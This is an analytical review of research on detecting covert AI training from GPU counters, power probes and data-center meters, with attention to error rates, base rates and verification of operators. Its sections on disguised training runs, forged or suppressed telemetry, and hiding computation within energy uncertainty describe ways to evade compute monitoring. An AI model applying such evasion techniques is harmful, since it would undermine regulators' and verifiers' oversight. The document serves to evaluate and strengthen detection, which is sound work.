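In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a detector of AI training that uses GPU counters. They trained a classifier on about 1,400 short recordings of AI training and other work, including some scientific programs. Nobody has published a detector that works from storage records alone. Robi Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to restrict AI training. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers, such rules would leave physics simulation, graphics rendering and the use of finished models unrestricted. The detector therefore classifies only whether a GPU is training a model.

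Most of the non-training GPU work in this study was inference, or running a finished model, so the published error rates mainly describe how well the detector tells training from inference. At a supercomputing center, most of the non-training GPU work is simulation.

### Nine signals and 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari read nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, processor clock speed, memory clock speed, and the data entering and the data leaving the GPU over PCIe, its link to the rest of the computer. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the program. WAVE, a method that reads much finer counters through a debugging tool, makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

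The two researchers started every run themselves, so their labels are more reliable than the keyword labels from Perlmutter and Summit. They used nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the A100, H100, H200 and B200 chips used in large data centers.

| Class | Kind of run | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Undisguised, with models of up to 70 billion parameters | 446 |
| Training | Disguised as other work | 421 |
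| Not training | Inference, mostly with language models | 352 |
| Not training | Scientific computing | 65 |
| Not training | Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Not training | Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| Not training | Idle GPU | 34 |
| Not training | Other | 14 |

The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each. It is unclear how many different workloads (programs with a particular model or setting) they cover, because the paper gives inconsistent counts. The text lists 93 training, 40 inference and 19 other workloads, a total of 152. A table lists only 16 other workloads, which reduces the total to 149, and the paper also states a total of 162.

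### From thirty readings to a label

The classifier works on short windows of a recording instead of whole jobs:

1. It cuts the recording into 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 15 seconds.
2. It computes 166 features for each window. Thirteen statistics for each of the nine signals, such as the mean, the maximum and the spread, account for 117 of them.
3. A random forest of 400 trees estimates the probability that the GPU was training a model.
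4. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the window counts as training.

Another fifteen features are autocorrelations, which compare a signal with itself 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds later. If a training step takes ten seconds, power rises and falls every ten seconds, so each reading resembles the one ten seconds after it. A simulation that takes ten seconds to compute each time step would show the same pattern. Most of the remaining features combine two signals, test for regular cycles in power, or describe how memory use grew after the run began.

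The rhythm may not matter much. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and 98.21% with 30-second windows, and five readings are too few to reveal a ten-second cycle. The forest probably relied mostly on how high the signals were and how much they varied, as the best classifiers in the MIT challenge seem to have done.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari recommend two forests in sequence. The first separates AI from everything else, and the second separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power or memory. The first forest would have to distinguish simulations from AI, but they report no separate score for that forest. They write that it relies partly on sustained tensor-core use, which none of the nine signals measures.

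### Three times the arithmetic

Rahman and Tajdari argue that training is hard to hide because a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. They take this ratio from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains it. In the forward pass, each weight of a linear layer is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs two calculations of the same size. One finds the gradient for the layer's weights, and the other finds the gradient for its inputs, which the program needs to continue back to the previous layer.

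Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token, and inference about two. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 42 billion operations per token for training and 14 billion for inference. These figures leave out a part of the calculation that becomes large only with long texts. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that someone hiding a training run can spread its energy use over time or train less, but cannot train on the same number of tokens with only the energy that inference would need.

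The difficulty is that a monitor doesn't measure how many tokens a job has processed. A GPU running inference at full power for an hour uses as much energy as one training at full power, but processes about three times as many tokens. In practice, though, inference often draws less power, partly because generating text one token at a time leaves the arithmetic circuits waiting for memory.

The argument has even less bearing on simulation, which has no forward pass to compare with and can use as much energy as training does. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) grouped programs by the distribution of their power readings on an AMD GPU, to choose clock-speed limits for them. The group with the most frequent power spikes included three simulations (LAMMPS, LULESH and LSMS), an image generator and language-model inference. In their discussion, Jain and colleagues also place a ResNet-50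 training run in this group, although their table lists ResNet-50 under "mixed". The closest match they found for the power profile of one language model running inference was MILC, a particle-physics simulation.

High power is therefore a poor sign of training on a machine that runs simulations. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also uses eight other signals, but only a test on simulations can show whether those are enough to distinguish training from simulation.

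### What the 98.2% covers

The main result comes from five-fold cross-validation, with all windows from one run kept in the same fold. This avoids the overlap that probably inflated the MIT scores. But each workload had about nine runs, so for most test runs, the training data still included other runs of the same workload.

In this test, the random forest had an accuracy of 98.21%, a recall of 98.90%, a precision of 97.39% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, had an accuracy of 89.81%.

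Rahman and Tajdari call this result "non-adversarial", but it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all the disguised runs. They also write that the classifier is 100% accurate on new, undisguised runs on any of the nine GPU models. That figure can't come from the same test, because every disguised run was a training run, so the false alarms must have come from undisguised runs. The 100% may refer to whole runs instead of windows, or to a classifier that was trained without disguised runs and so labeled a narrower range of activity as training.

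Another of their tests is closer to the one a supercomputing center needs. They trained a classifier on all the undisguised workloads except one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each workload. The average accuracy was 97.6%. This is a good result on unseen workloads, though a held-out workload could be a familiar program with a different model. The average also doesn't show which workloads caused the errors. With about 90 workloads, a 2.4% error rate is equivalent to misclassifying about two workloads from beginning to end, and both could have been simulations.

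### A GPU model held out

Rahman and Tajdari also trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this so that each model was tested once. It was 100% accurate on every GPU model except the B200, where its accuracy was 99.4% according to the paper's text and 99.80% according to the table.

These scores are higher than the 98.2% for a test that should have been easier because the training data included the same GPU model. The difference is most striking for the laptop GPU. The classifier was 95.14% accurate on it after training on other runs from that GPU, but 100% accurate after training only on the other eight GPU models. Those eight supplied far more runs, many of them of the same programs, which may explain some of the difference. The held-out test may also have excluded the disguised runs, though the paper doesn't say so.

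The classifier was less accurate when trained on a single GPU model. Accuracy stayed above 90% when it was trained on one data-center model and tested on another, but was often below 50% when it was trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data-center one. A supercomputing center would therefore do better to train on recordings from several data-center GPU models than on recordings from a consumer GPU.

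The test with eight models shows that the classifier can recognize familiar programs on unfamiliar hardware. Earlier studies mostly left open whether this was possible, and Gangwal and colleagues' mining signatures did not carry over to a laptop with a different processor. A center that adopted the detector would usually have unfamiliar programs as well, and the paper reports no test that held out both programs and hardware.

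### Sixty-five scientific runs

Neither the main text nor the appendix gives an error rate for the scientific runs alone. The published figures only allow a wide range. The 65 scientific runs make up about 12% of the 537 runs that were not training. Suppose all runs produced about the same number of windows. If no false alarm came from a scientific run, the false-positive rate for science was zero. If every false alarm did, it was

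3.06% × 537 ÷ 65 = about 25%

The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because inference is a more likely source of false alarms. It uses the same models as training and performs the same forward pass. In a separate experiment on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference configurations and compared how many operations they performed per byte moved from memory. The ratio was within the range for training in 101 of them (35%). Rahman and Tajdari took this as evidence that a single ratio is not enough and that a detector needs measurements over time. None of the 286 configurations was a simulation.

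Even a perfect score on the 65 runs would be weak evidence that the detector works on the codes supercomputers mostly run. Rahman and Tajdari give Fourier transforms and n-body simulation (which tracks many particles or planets as they attract each other) as examples of their scientific workloads. They don't mention VASP or any other plane-wave chemistry code, probably the hardest kind of simulation to tell from training. No run used more than eight GPUs or more than one computer, so no simulation had to wait for messages from other nodes. The runs lasted only a few minutes, so a simulation would rarely have reached the point where it saves its state.

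Rahman and Tajdari cite two works as evidence that telemetry can separate AI from other computing. One is the MIT challenge, which has no simulations among its labels. They list the other as "Classifying HPC and machine learning workloads from system telemetry" (2025), but the link leads to *Monitoring and characterizing GPU usage*, a 2023 conference paper by Weakley, Michael and colleagues. Its abstract describes a way to track how much researchers use GPUs.

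Other counters might help identify simulations. *Workload Classification & Health States*, the guide to a GPU monitor from the Kempner Institute, an AI institute at Harvard, lists simple rules based on DCGM counters. The monitor labels a GPU as doing scientific work if its 64-bit circuits are active at least 20% of the time and its multiprocessors at least 50%. But it checks for tensor-core activity first, so it would label a simulation that uses both kinds of circuit as "tensor compute". On Perlmutter, 18% of jobs in March 2025 used both. The rules also don't distinguish training from inference. The nine NVML signals appear to do that well, so a detector for a supercomputer might need both sets of counters.

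A center could find the missing error rate by recording its twenty or so most common GPU simulations and testing the detector on them. Most existing records would be too coarse. Perlmutter takes a reading every ten seconds, so a 30-second window would contain three readings instead of thirty, and the detector could not calculate autocorrelations at lags of 1, 2 and 5 seconds.

### How many alarms would be right

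The table shows how this detector would classify 10,000 windows at its published recall and false-positive rate, depending on how many of them came from training.

| Share of windows that are training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 14% | 1,385 | 263 | 84% |
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

In the first row, the detector finds 99 of the 100 training windows but also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, so three out of four alarms are false. The last row resembles the published test, where precision was as high as 97.39% because more than half of the windows came from training.

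All windows are equally long, so the relevant base rate is the share of GPU time that goes to training, not the share of jobs. In the Perlmutter charts from 2023, machine learning made up 2.6% of jobs but 14% of GPU-hours. If all of that machine learning had been training, about 84% of alarms would have been correct.

For nine out of ten alarms to be correct when only 1% of GPU time is training, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.11%, one twenty-eighth of the published rate. The center could raise the probability threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari describe this tradeoff but don't report the detector's scores at other thresholds.

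The calculation also assumes that simulations cause false alarms as often as the study's mixture of inference, mining, rendering and idle GPUs. At a center where 1% of GPU time was training and the rest was simulation, about 4% of alarms would be correct if the false-alarm rate for simulations were 25%, the upper end of the range above, and all of them would be correct if it were zero. The uncertainty about the 65 scientific runs therefore matters more here than whether overall accuracy is 97% or 99%.

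### From windows to jobs

A center would want to know which jobs were training, and a long job contains many windows. A simulation that runs for a day on one GPU fills 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, even if the windows don't overlap. At the published rate, about 88 of them would be false alarms. If the center flagged every job with at least one alarm, it would flag nearly every long simulation. If the errors were independent, half of all simulations would have a false alarm within 12 minutes.

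The center could instead flag a job only if most of its windows looked like training. This rule would almost never flag a day-long simulation if errors were independent from window to window, but they probably are not, because a simulation does much the same thing for hours.

Suppose a center runs 1,000 equally long simulations, and the detector flags 3.1% of all their windows. If those false alarms were spread evenly, each simulation would be flagged 3.1% of the time, and a majority rule would clear all 1,000. But if the detector flagged every window of 31 simulations and none of the other 969, the majority rule would wrongly flag those 31 jobs, and watching them for longer wouldn't help. If the 31 all ran the same chemistry code, its users would be flagged every time. The window error rate is the same in both cases, but the center could tell them apart by looking at the error rate for each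 program.

Training jobs also contain windows with no training, for example while the job loads data or tests the model, and how a study labels these windows affects its scores. Rahman and Tajdari appear to give every window the label of its run. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which uses measurements taken outside the GPU's own software, counts a five-second window as training only if it contains a complete update of the weights. That definition comes from Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). A job with ten-second training steps would have no training windows under this definition, but all its windows would count as training if they took the label of the run. Window scores from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable.

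### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari disguised nearly half of the training runs as other work. Over five rounds, they alternated between designing disguises and retraining the classifier, producing 20 families of disguise. The classifier missed many disguised runs before it was trained on any of them. Once it had been trained on a particular disguise, it detected every run that used it.

The more realistic test held one family at a time out of training and tested the detector on it. Accuracy averaged 95.2% across the 18 families that did not depend on knowledge of the detector, with each family weighted equally. It was at least 98% for most of these families but 59% for the worst. The other two families were designed with access to an earlier version of the detector. When trained without the family being tested, the updated detector detected 43% of the runs in one and 87% in the other.

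These figures measure only how much training the detector catches. Examples of AI training that resemble inference or simulation could also make the classifier flag more real inference and simulation, and Rahman and Tajdari don't report how the false-positive rate changed from round to round. If 1% of windows were training, a recall of 43% and the overall false-positive rate of 3.06% would mean that only about 12% of alarms were correct. Detection is more promising for long jobs, because a run flagged in 43% of its windows would still stand out if ordinary jobs were flagged in only 3%. It wouldn't stand out if some simulations were flagged in 25% or more of theirs.

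The detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and write that the classifier learned to recognize the exchanges of weights and gradients in sharded training. But NVLink traffic isn't one of the nine signals, and they list it among the DCGM counters that a future system could add. The classifier may have picked up indirect effects of this traffic, such as regular dips in power while GPUs wait for each other, or it may have relied on something else. GPUs also wait for each other in large simulations, so a classifier that relies on these dips could mistake simulations for training.

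All of these results depend on the NVML readings being genuine. In a later Manifund funding proposal, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman notes that software running beside the training job could fake the readings, and plans to add sensors outside the GPU.

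## Power draw measured by the center and by an outside meter

A meter on a power cable, one kind of sensor outside the GPU, gives a detector a single signal instead of the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used. But software on the computer can't falsify the meter's readings and can only affect them by changing how much power the computer draws.

Supercomputing centers have long collected power readings. Ates and colleagues reached an F-score of 0.931 on their eleven benchmarks using power alone. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* cites other studies that identified supercomputer workloads by power, including a 2021 study by Köhler and colleagues, and notes that these studies all assume nobody is trying to hide anything.

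### One sensor for 36 nodes

Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tried to identify programs with one sensor for a whole rack. They contrast this with an earlier study that distinguished ten programs but needed a meter on every node. The rack was a 36-node production machine at Berkeley Lab. The sensor, a type designed for electricity grids, recorded the rack's supply current 120 times a second.

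They ran twelve benchmarks that imitate scientific codes, 50 times each with the same input. Two finished too quickly to use. For the other ten, they cut each recording into two-second windows and trained a random forest on groups of four consecutive windows. These are the scores when only one benchmark ran on the rack:

| Benchmark | F-score |
|---|---|
| AMG, GTC, miniFE | 1.00 |
| BT | 0.95 |
| LU | 0.94 |
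| SP | 0.89 |
| MG | 0.70 |
| EP | 0.50 |
| IS | 0.28 |
| CG | 0.06 |

The average is 0.73, but the method recognized some programs every time and others hardly at all. It found only 3% of the CG samples. It found every IS sample, but 83% of the samples it labeled IS came from other programs. Copos and Peisert explain that the method works best on programs that draw a lot of power in a distinctive pattern, and poorly on programs such as EP, whose power draw barely changes.

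Several jobs usually share a rack, and the sensor measures only their combined power draw. Copos and Peisert imitated this by adding recordings of other benchmarks to that of the one they wanted to identify, rather than running jobs side by side. Accuracy fell as they added more recordings, but they could still identify miniFE among ten other programs with about 93% precision and recall.

The method may also fail on a different rack. Copos and Peisert expected it to work on any rack with roughly the same number and type of components, but they trained and tested it on only one. None of the programs in their study trained a neural network.

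### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single GPU, an NVIDIA H200, but sampled much faster, taking ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They put a Rogowski coil around the GPU's supply cables. The coil is a loop that produces a voltage when the current in the cables changes, so it can't measure a steady current.

Their 930 recordings fall into three classes:

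- 510 of training, with 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters
- 170 of inference, with the same models
- 250 of non-AI work

One random forest separates AI from non-AI work, and a second separates training from inference. They use 30 features, such as the share of the signal in each frequency range and how often the current switches between high and low. None depends on how much current the GPU draws overall, so the detector can't label a GPU as training just because it is busy.

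The forests were 97% accurate on language models that were not in their training data. Labeling every recording as training would have been 55% accurate. The macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, was 0.955.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update makes training stand out. The forward and backward passes multiply large matrices and keep the arithmetic circuits busy. In the update, the program changes every trainable weight but does only a few calculations on each, so the circuits mostly wait for memory. The current drops briefly and its fluctuations shift to lower frequencies. Inference has no update, so it lacks this regular dip.

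The recordings suited this method because every training recording contained at least one complete update. For three models, Gargiulo and Kulp had to reduce the work per update so that a complete update fit into five seconds.

The detector's accuracy was still 94.6% with about 38,000 readings a second instead of ten million, because nearly all the useful signal lies at low frequencies. The choice of features seems to matter more. When *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* repeated the analysis on the same recordings with 25 features and 200,000 readings a second, accuracy was 90.8% and macro-averaged F1 was 0.891.

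Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, leaving each out of training in turn. The detector caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of them. For the fourth, the average detection rate over the 17 models had a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 88%. Adding a rule that detects the dip raised that interval to 98 to 100%.

They compare these results with a 98.2% average that they wrongly attribute to Rahman and Tajdari's test on unseen disguises. That figure comes from ordinary cross-validation. Rahman and Tajdari's average on unseen disguises was 95.2%, excluding the two disguises designed with access to the detector.

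### Sorting, copying and matrix products

The non-AI class has 25 labels with ten recordings each, and none of them is a simulation code. One label is an idle GPU, and the other 24 are single operations that the GPU repeats for the whole recording. These operations include matrix products, Fourier transforms, sorting, copying data and generating random numbers. Some are parts of neural networks, such as the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities.

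Simulations combine many of these operations in a cycle. VASP, for example, alternates between matrix algebra and Fourier transforms. If the GPU spends more time waiting for memory during the Fourier transforms, the current could dip once per cycle, much as it does during a weight update. A GPU that only multiplies matrices, or only computes Fourier transforms, has no such cycle, so the 97% doesn't show whether the detector would mistake VASP for training.

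Even for the operations it did include, the overall accuracy doesn't determine the false-positive rate. The unrounded accuracy was 96.6%, so about 32 recordings were mislabeled. The false-positive rate for non-AI work would be about 13% if all 32 were non-AI recordings labeled as training, and zero if they were all confusions between training and inference.

### Recognizing the declared work instead

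*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses the same model of GPU, but its detector is trained only on the work the operator declares the GPU will do. In this study, the declared work was generating text with a language model, processing prompts, and idling.

The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recordings at random values of their features. A recording unlike the others ends up alone after a few splits, so it gets a high score. The monitor checks a five-second window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

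The study recorded current for 23.4 hours. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, although it had not been fitted to any examples of training. On the test day, it also detected all 188 episodes of training mixed into declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The GPU generated text for only 28 minutes and processed no prompts. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but the true rate during text generation could still be as high as 6.3 an hour.

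An alarm from this detector means only that the work is undeclared. When the GPU ran non-AI operations that weren't in the declaration, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. The detector would probably also flag an undeclared simulation. A supercomputing center could declare its simulations, but it would need recordings of every one. When the study left prompt processing out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it, even though prompt processing and text generation used the same language model.

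The recordings also need to cover several days. A detector fitted to about four minutes of text generation from one run flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of text generation on other days. The GPU and the program were the same throughout, so a single GPU's current can change enough to cause false alarms.

For comparison, the study trained the kind of classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp used. Its labeled examples of training, inference and non-AI work came from the same GPU. The classifier raised no alarm in 57 minutes of non-AI work, which is some evidence that current can separate training from simple GPU operations. But it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of text generation.

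Teaching a classifier to catch disguised training can also make it mislabel other work as training. In another test, the study trained Gargiulo and Kulp's forests on the pair's published recordings and applied them to its own recordings. The forests labeled 2.4% of prompt-processing windows as training when they had learned from no disguised examples, and 100% when such examples were included.

### The rhythm of training in a data center's power

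Putting a probe on every GPU in a large machine would take a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask whether one meter for a whole data center could be enough. Their power readings come from a computer model, not a real data center.

In this model, power is high while the GPUs compute each training step and lower while they exchange gradients. All the GPUs go through these two phases together, about once a second, so the data center's total power rises and falls at that rate. Inference has no fixed rate because requests arrive and finish at different times.

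The rate of a real training run drifts as GPUs heat up or network links slow down. The detector therefore has to follow a moving signal:

1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It computes the contrast of each frequency, which is the logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
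4. It finds the sequence of frequencies, one per frame, with the highest score:

score = (sum of contrasts − sum of frequency jumps) ÷ number of frames

Jumps are measured in units of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second. The penalty lets the detector follow a slow drift but stops it from joining random peaks. The detector classifies a recording as training if the score exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

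The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when their rate drifted a lot. It detected 27% of five-minute recordings of runs that used the most effective disguise. A second test combined the evidence from a whole day and detected 87% of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. If each recording were judged separately, a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording would produce about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 recordings.

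The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The ten-second power readings that many supercomputing centers keep would be far too slow. The large training job in the earlier example took ten seconds per step, or 0.1 cycles per second, which is below the frequency range this detector searches. Kimpson and colleagues note that longer frames could extend the range lower.

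Kimpson and colleagues state that the detector finds a regular schedule, not training itself. They tested this with five generated loads that don't train a model. One imitates a non-AI program that repeats a GPU operation in a training-like cycle. They also tried three classifiers that used more features than the single score, and all three labeled this load as training in every recording.

This result suggests that simulations might cause false alarms, but the team did not measure one. It generated the non-AI program's power draw from its model of training, and only made the changes between phases more gradual. A simulation with about one time step per second might look similar if its nodes all compute and then all wait for data. One with twenty steps per second, as in the earlier halo-exchange example, has its main rhythm outside the detector's range. These examples don't establish how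 often real simulations would cause false alarms.

### Energy and the amount of computation

The same three researchers also asked how much hidden computation a power meter could rule out. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), they measured NVIDIA A100 GPUs running matrix products. The total energy is

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

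A meter measures only the total power draw. The energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, since 32-bit arithmetic uses far more energy than 8-bit arithmetic. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of nearly two, and products full of zeros used the least energy.

An operator could use this uncertainty to hide work. An operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. If the operator runs the declared work at the low end, the meter's owner still has to allow for the high end. The difference of 1.09 picojoules per operation would be enough for about two hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each.

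In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the most the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the GPU performs 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones. A real schedule may not reach this upper limit, but the team constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The strictest extra checks, such as running the declared work again under known conditions, lowered the limit to 0.059.

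These figures relate total energy to the amount of computation. They show that a center can't reliably calculate the number of training operations from its electricity use. They don't show whether a pattern in power draw over time, such as the dip during a weight update, could identify training.

### Can power alone separate training from simulation?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that power monitoring can't tell AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling without other signals. Ansari gives no measurement or source for this claim, and wrote in April 2026, before the GPU probe and data-center studies appeared. Ansari also says that no published study had quantified the false-positive rate of detecting training by power, and calls for such figures before regulators rely on the method.

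Ansari is more optimistic about classifiers that combine several signals, but the evidence Ansari cites is 95% accuracy on the MIT SuperCloud data, which have no labeled simulations.

The later studies do report false alarms, but mostly for inference. The table shows what each power study could compare.

| Study | Where it measured power | Non-AI work | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | One rack | 12 scientific benchmarks | None |
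| Gargiulo and Kulp | One GPU | 24 single operations and idling | 17 language models |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | One GPU | Idling, matrix products, memory-heavy operations and periodic decoys | One small language model |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | Generated traces | Generated traces |

None of these studies measured both AI training and a simulation code, so none of them can confirm or refute Ansari's claim directly.

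The claim is most convincing for average power. Training and simulation jobs can both keep a machine near full power for days, and Jain and colleagues found that one language model's power profile most closely matched that of a particle-physics simulation. The energy measurements on A100s also support the claim, because jobs that use the same amount of energy can do very different amounts of arithmetic.

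The claim is less certain for power measured over time. Copos and Peisert could recognize some scientific programs by their power patterns, so a power trace contains more information than its average. Kimpson and colleagues make a strong argument that, at the scale of a data center, no detector can separate two jobs with identical power traces. But it is unknown how often a climate model and a training run have traces that similar.

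A fast probe on the GPU has the best chance of proving Ansari wrong, because it can detect the weight update within each training step. Gargiulo and Kulp could test this with little extra work by recording a few simulation codes on the same H200 and leaving one out of the classifier's training data. The false-positive rate for that code would be the first direct evidence on the question. A second test would need one meter measuring many GPUs, where the power dips of separate jobs overlap and simulations also pause to exchange data.

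## When the operator of the supercomputer is the party being checked

Most of the detectors described so far rely on readings that the center's own software collects. A center can reasonably use these readings to check its users, who have little access to the monitoring system, but an outside party (the verifier) cannot reasonably rely on them to check the center itself. For example, an inspector might want to know whether a national laboratory is training an AI model that an agreement forbids.

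### Who controls the path from sensor to report

A power reading passes through five stages. A sensor on the GPU measures the power, and the driver, a program on the node, reads it. A collector such as LDMS fetches the reading from the driver and sends it to a database. The center's staff then use the database to write a report. A user, an intruder and the operator could each have a reason to hide a job, but they control different parts of this path.

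| Stage | User | Intruder with administrator rights on the compute nodes | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the GPU | Can only change what the job does | Controls its software settings | Has full physical access |
| Driver | No control | Control | Control |
| Collector | No control | Controls the part on those nodes | Control |
| Database | No control | Control only after a second break-in | Control |
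| Report | No control | No control, but false readings may reach it | Writes it |

Users who want to hide a training job therefore have to disguise the job itself, except from tools such as Darshan and XALT, which they can often avoid.

An intruder with administrator rights can tamper with a node's readings and logs, as the log cleaner found in 2020 showed. But to change copies that have already left the node, the intruder must also break into the server that stores them. The center's staff want to catch the intruder, so they have good reason to compare the copies.

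The operator controls all five stages, although the GPU's manufacturer supplies and signs its firmware, the software built into the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that whoever controls the host computer can still reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. The manufacturer also keeps the firmware's code secret, so a verifier can't inspect it.

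### Accuracy depends on true records

Rahman and Tajdari state that their detector's 98.2% accuracy holds only if the counters are trustworthy. Gargiulo and Kulp add that a better classifier cannot remove this dependence, because the operator's software reads the counters.

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a center is secretly training a model, and runs Rahman and Tajdari's detector on the center's records. For simplicity, assume that the published recall (98.9%) and false-positive rate (3.06%) apply to the center as a whole. If the verifier is certain the records are genuine and the detector finds no training, the verifier's estimate should fall to about 0.13%.

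If a center training in secret always sent records of permitted work instead, the detector would be just as likely to clear a guilty center as an innocent one, so the verifier's suspicion should stay at 10%. If a guilty center did this half the time, suspicion should fall to about 5.3%. Even a classifier with perfect recall would barely lower that figure.

An operator could also leave records out. Gaps are hard to interpret because honest centers have them too, such as the missing Darshan logs on Polaris. A verifier therefore needs other evidence that the operator's records are true and complete.

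### Where the operator's records still help

The same records are much more useful when the operator has no part in the violation. A center looking for miners among its users can trust its own database, as long as nobody has broken into it.

A cloud provider could do similar work for a regulator. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers keep records of their largest AI customers and check what those customers declare. A provider would first list the hardware configurations large enough to train a leading model, then collect labeled recordings of jobs on them and build a classifier or a set of thresholds. It would confirm the identity of each customer who wanted such a configuration, ask what they planned to run, and compare the answer with the telemetry. If the classifier was unsure, staff would investigate.

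Heim and colleagues think it would be very difficult or impossible for customers to alter the billing record of which hardware they rented and for how long. Customers could change their programs to produce different power or network readings, but this would probably slow the programs down. In six interviews, commercial providers said they often collect such readings already. Heim and colleagues caution that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

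A supercomputing center could take on this role fairly easily, because its users usually have to describe their planned work when they apply for computing time. But the center has to be independent of the user. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and an AI developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports if they are the same firm or close partners, and suggest extra outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection. A national laboratory that trains a model for its own government would have a similar conflict of interest.

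### Signed counters and attested software

One remedy is for the GPU to sign its own readings. The chip holds a private key that the operator can't extract, and the verifier uses the matching public key to check that nobody has changed a reading since the chip signed it. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it is running, a process called attestation.

Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements for using their detector on an untrustworthy operator:

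- a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with
- signed readings, with protection against someone sending old ones again
- proof that the monitoring program and its classifier are the approved versions

Signatures alone don't reveal missing readings. If the chip numbered each reading with a counter that can only go up, the verifier would notice a gap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such counters among the components that a trustworthy system might need, along with secure clocks, meters and memory. The paper's proposals would let chips verifiably report how much computation a training run used and which chips were connected. Some could also limit how many chips work together, but on a supercomputer this would restrict large simulations as well as training.

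Current chips fall well short of this. According to Monfared and colleagues, even NVIDIA's H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its activity. The H100 does offer Confidential Computing, which protects code and data from the machine's owner. But researchers have broken it at low cost, and NVIDIA doesn't claim that it withstands advanced physical attacks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixed record for such features. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module.

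Estimates of how long better hardware would take depend on the design. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for chip companies to develop secure metering inside the chip, and four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a separate secure processor in less than two years, then retrofit it to existing chips.

Old hardware is a serious obstacle for supercomputing centers, which keep their machines for years. Perlmutter's A100 GPUs lack Confidential Computing, which NVIDIA introduced with the later H100. Replacing all 7,168 A100s would cost about $215 million at $30,000 per H100, the price Baker and colleagues use in a similar calculation, and the new GPUs might still have security flaws.

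### Instruments that belong to the verifier

A verifier could avoid relying on the chip by measuring it from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp propose that an auditor own the current probe described in the previous section. In their tests, the four disguises used to mislead the probe slowed training by between 28% and 69% compared with ordinary training of the same model.

This alone doesn't make the probe trustworthy, because the probe sits in the operator's building. Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would need tamper-resistant electronics and probably continuous monitoring on site. So far, they have tested it on only one GPU.

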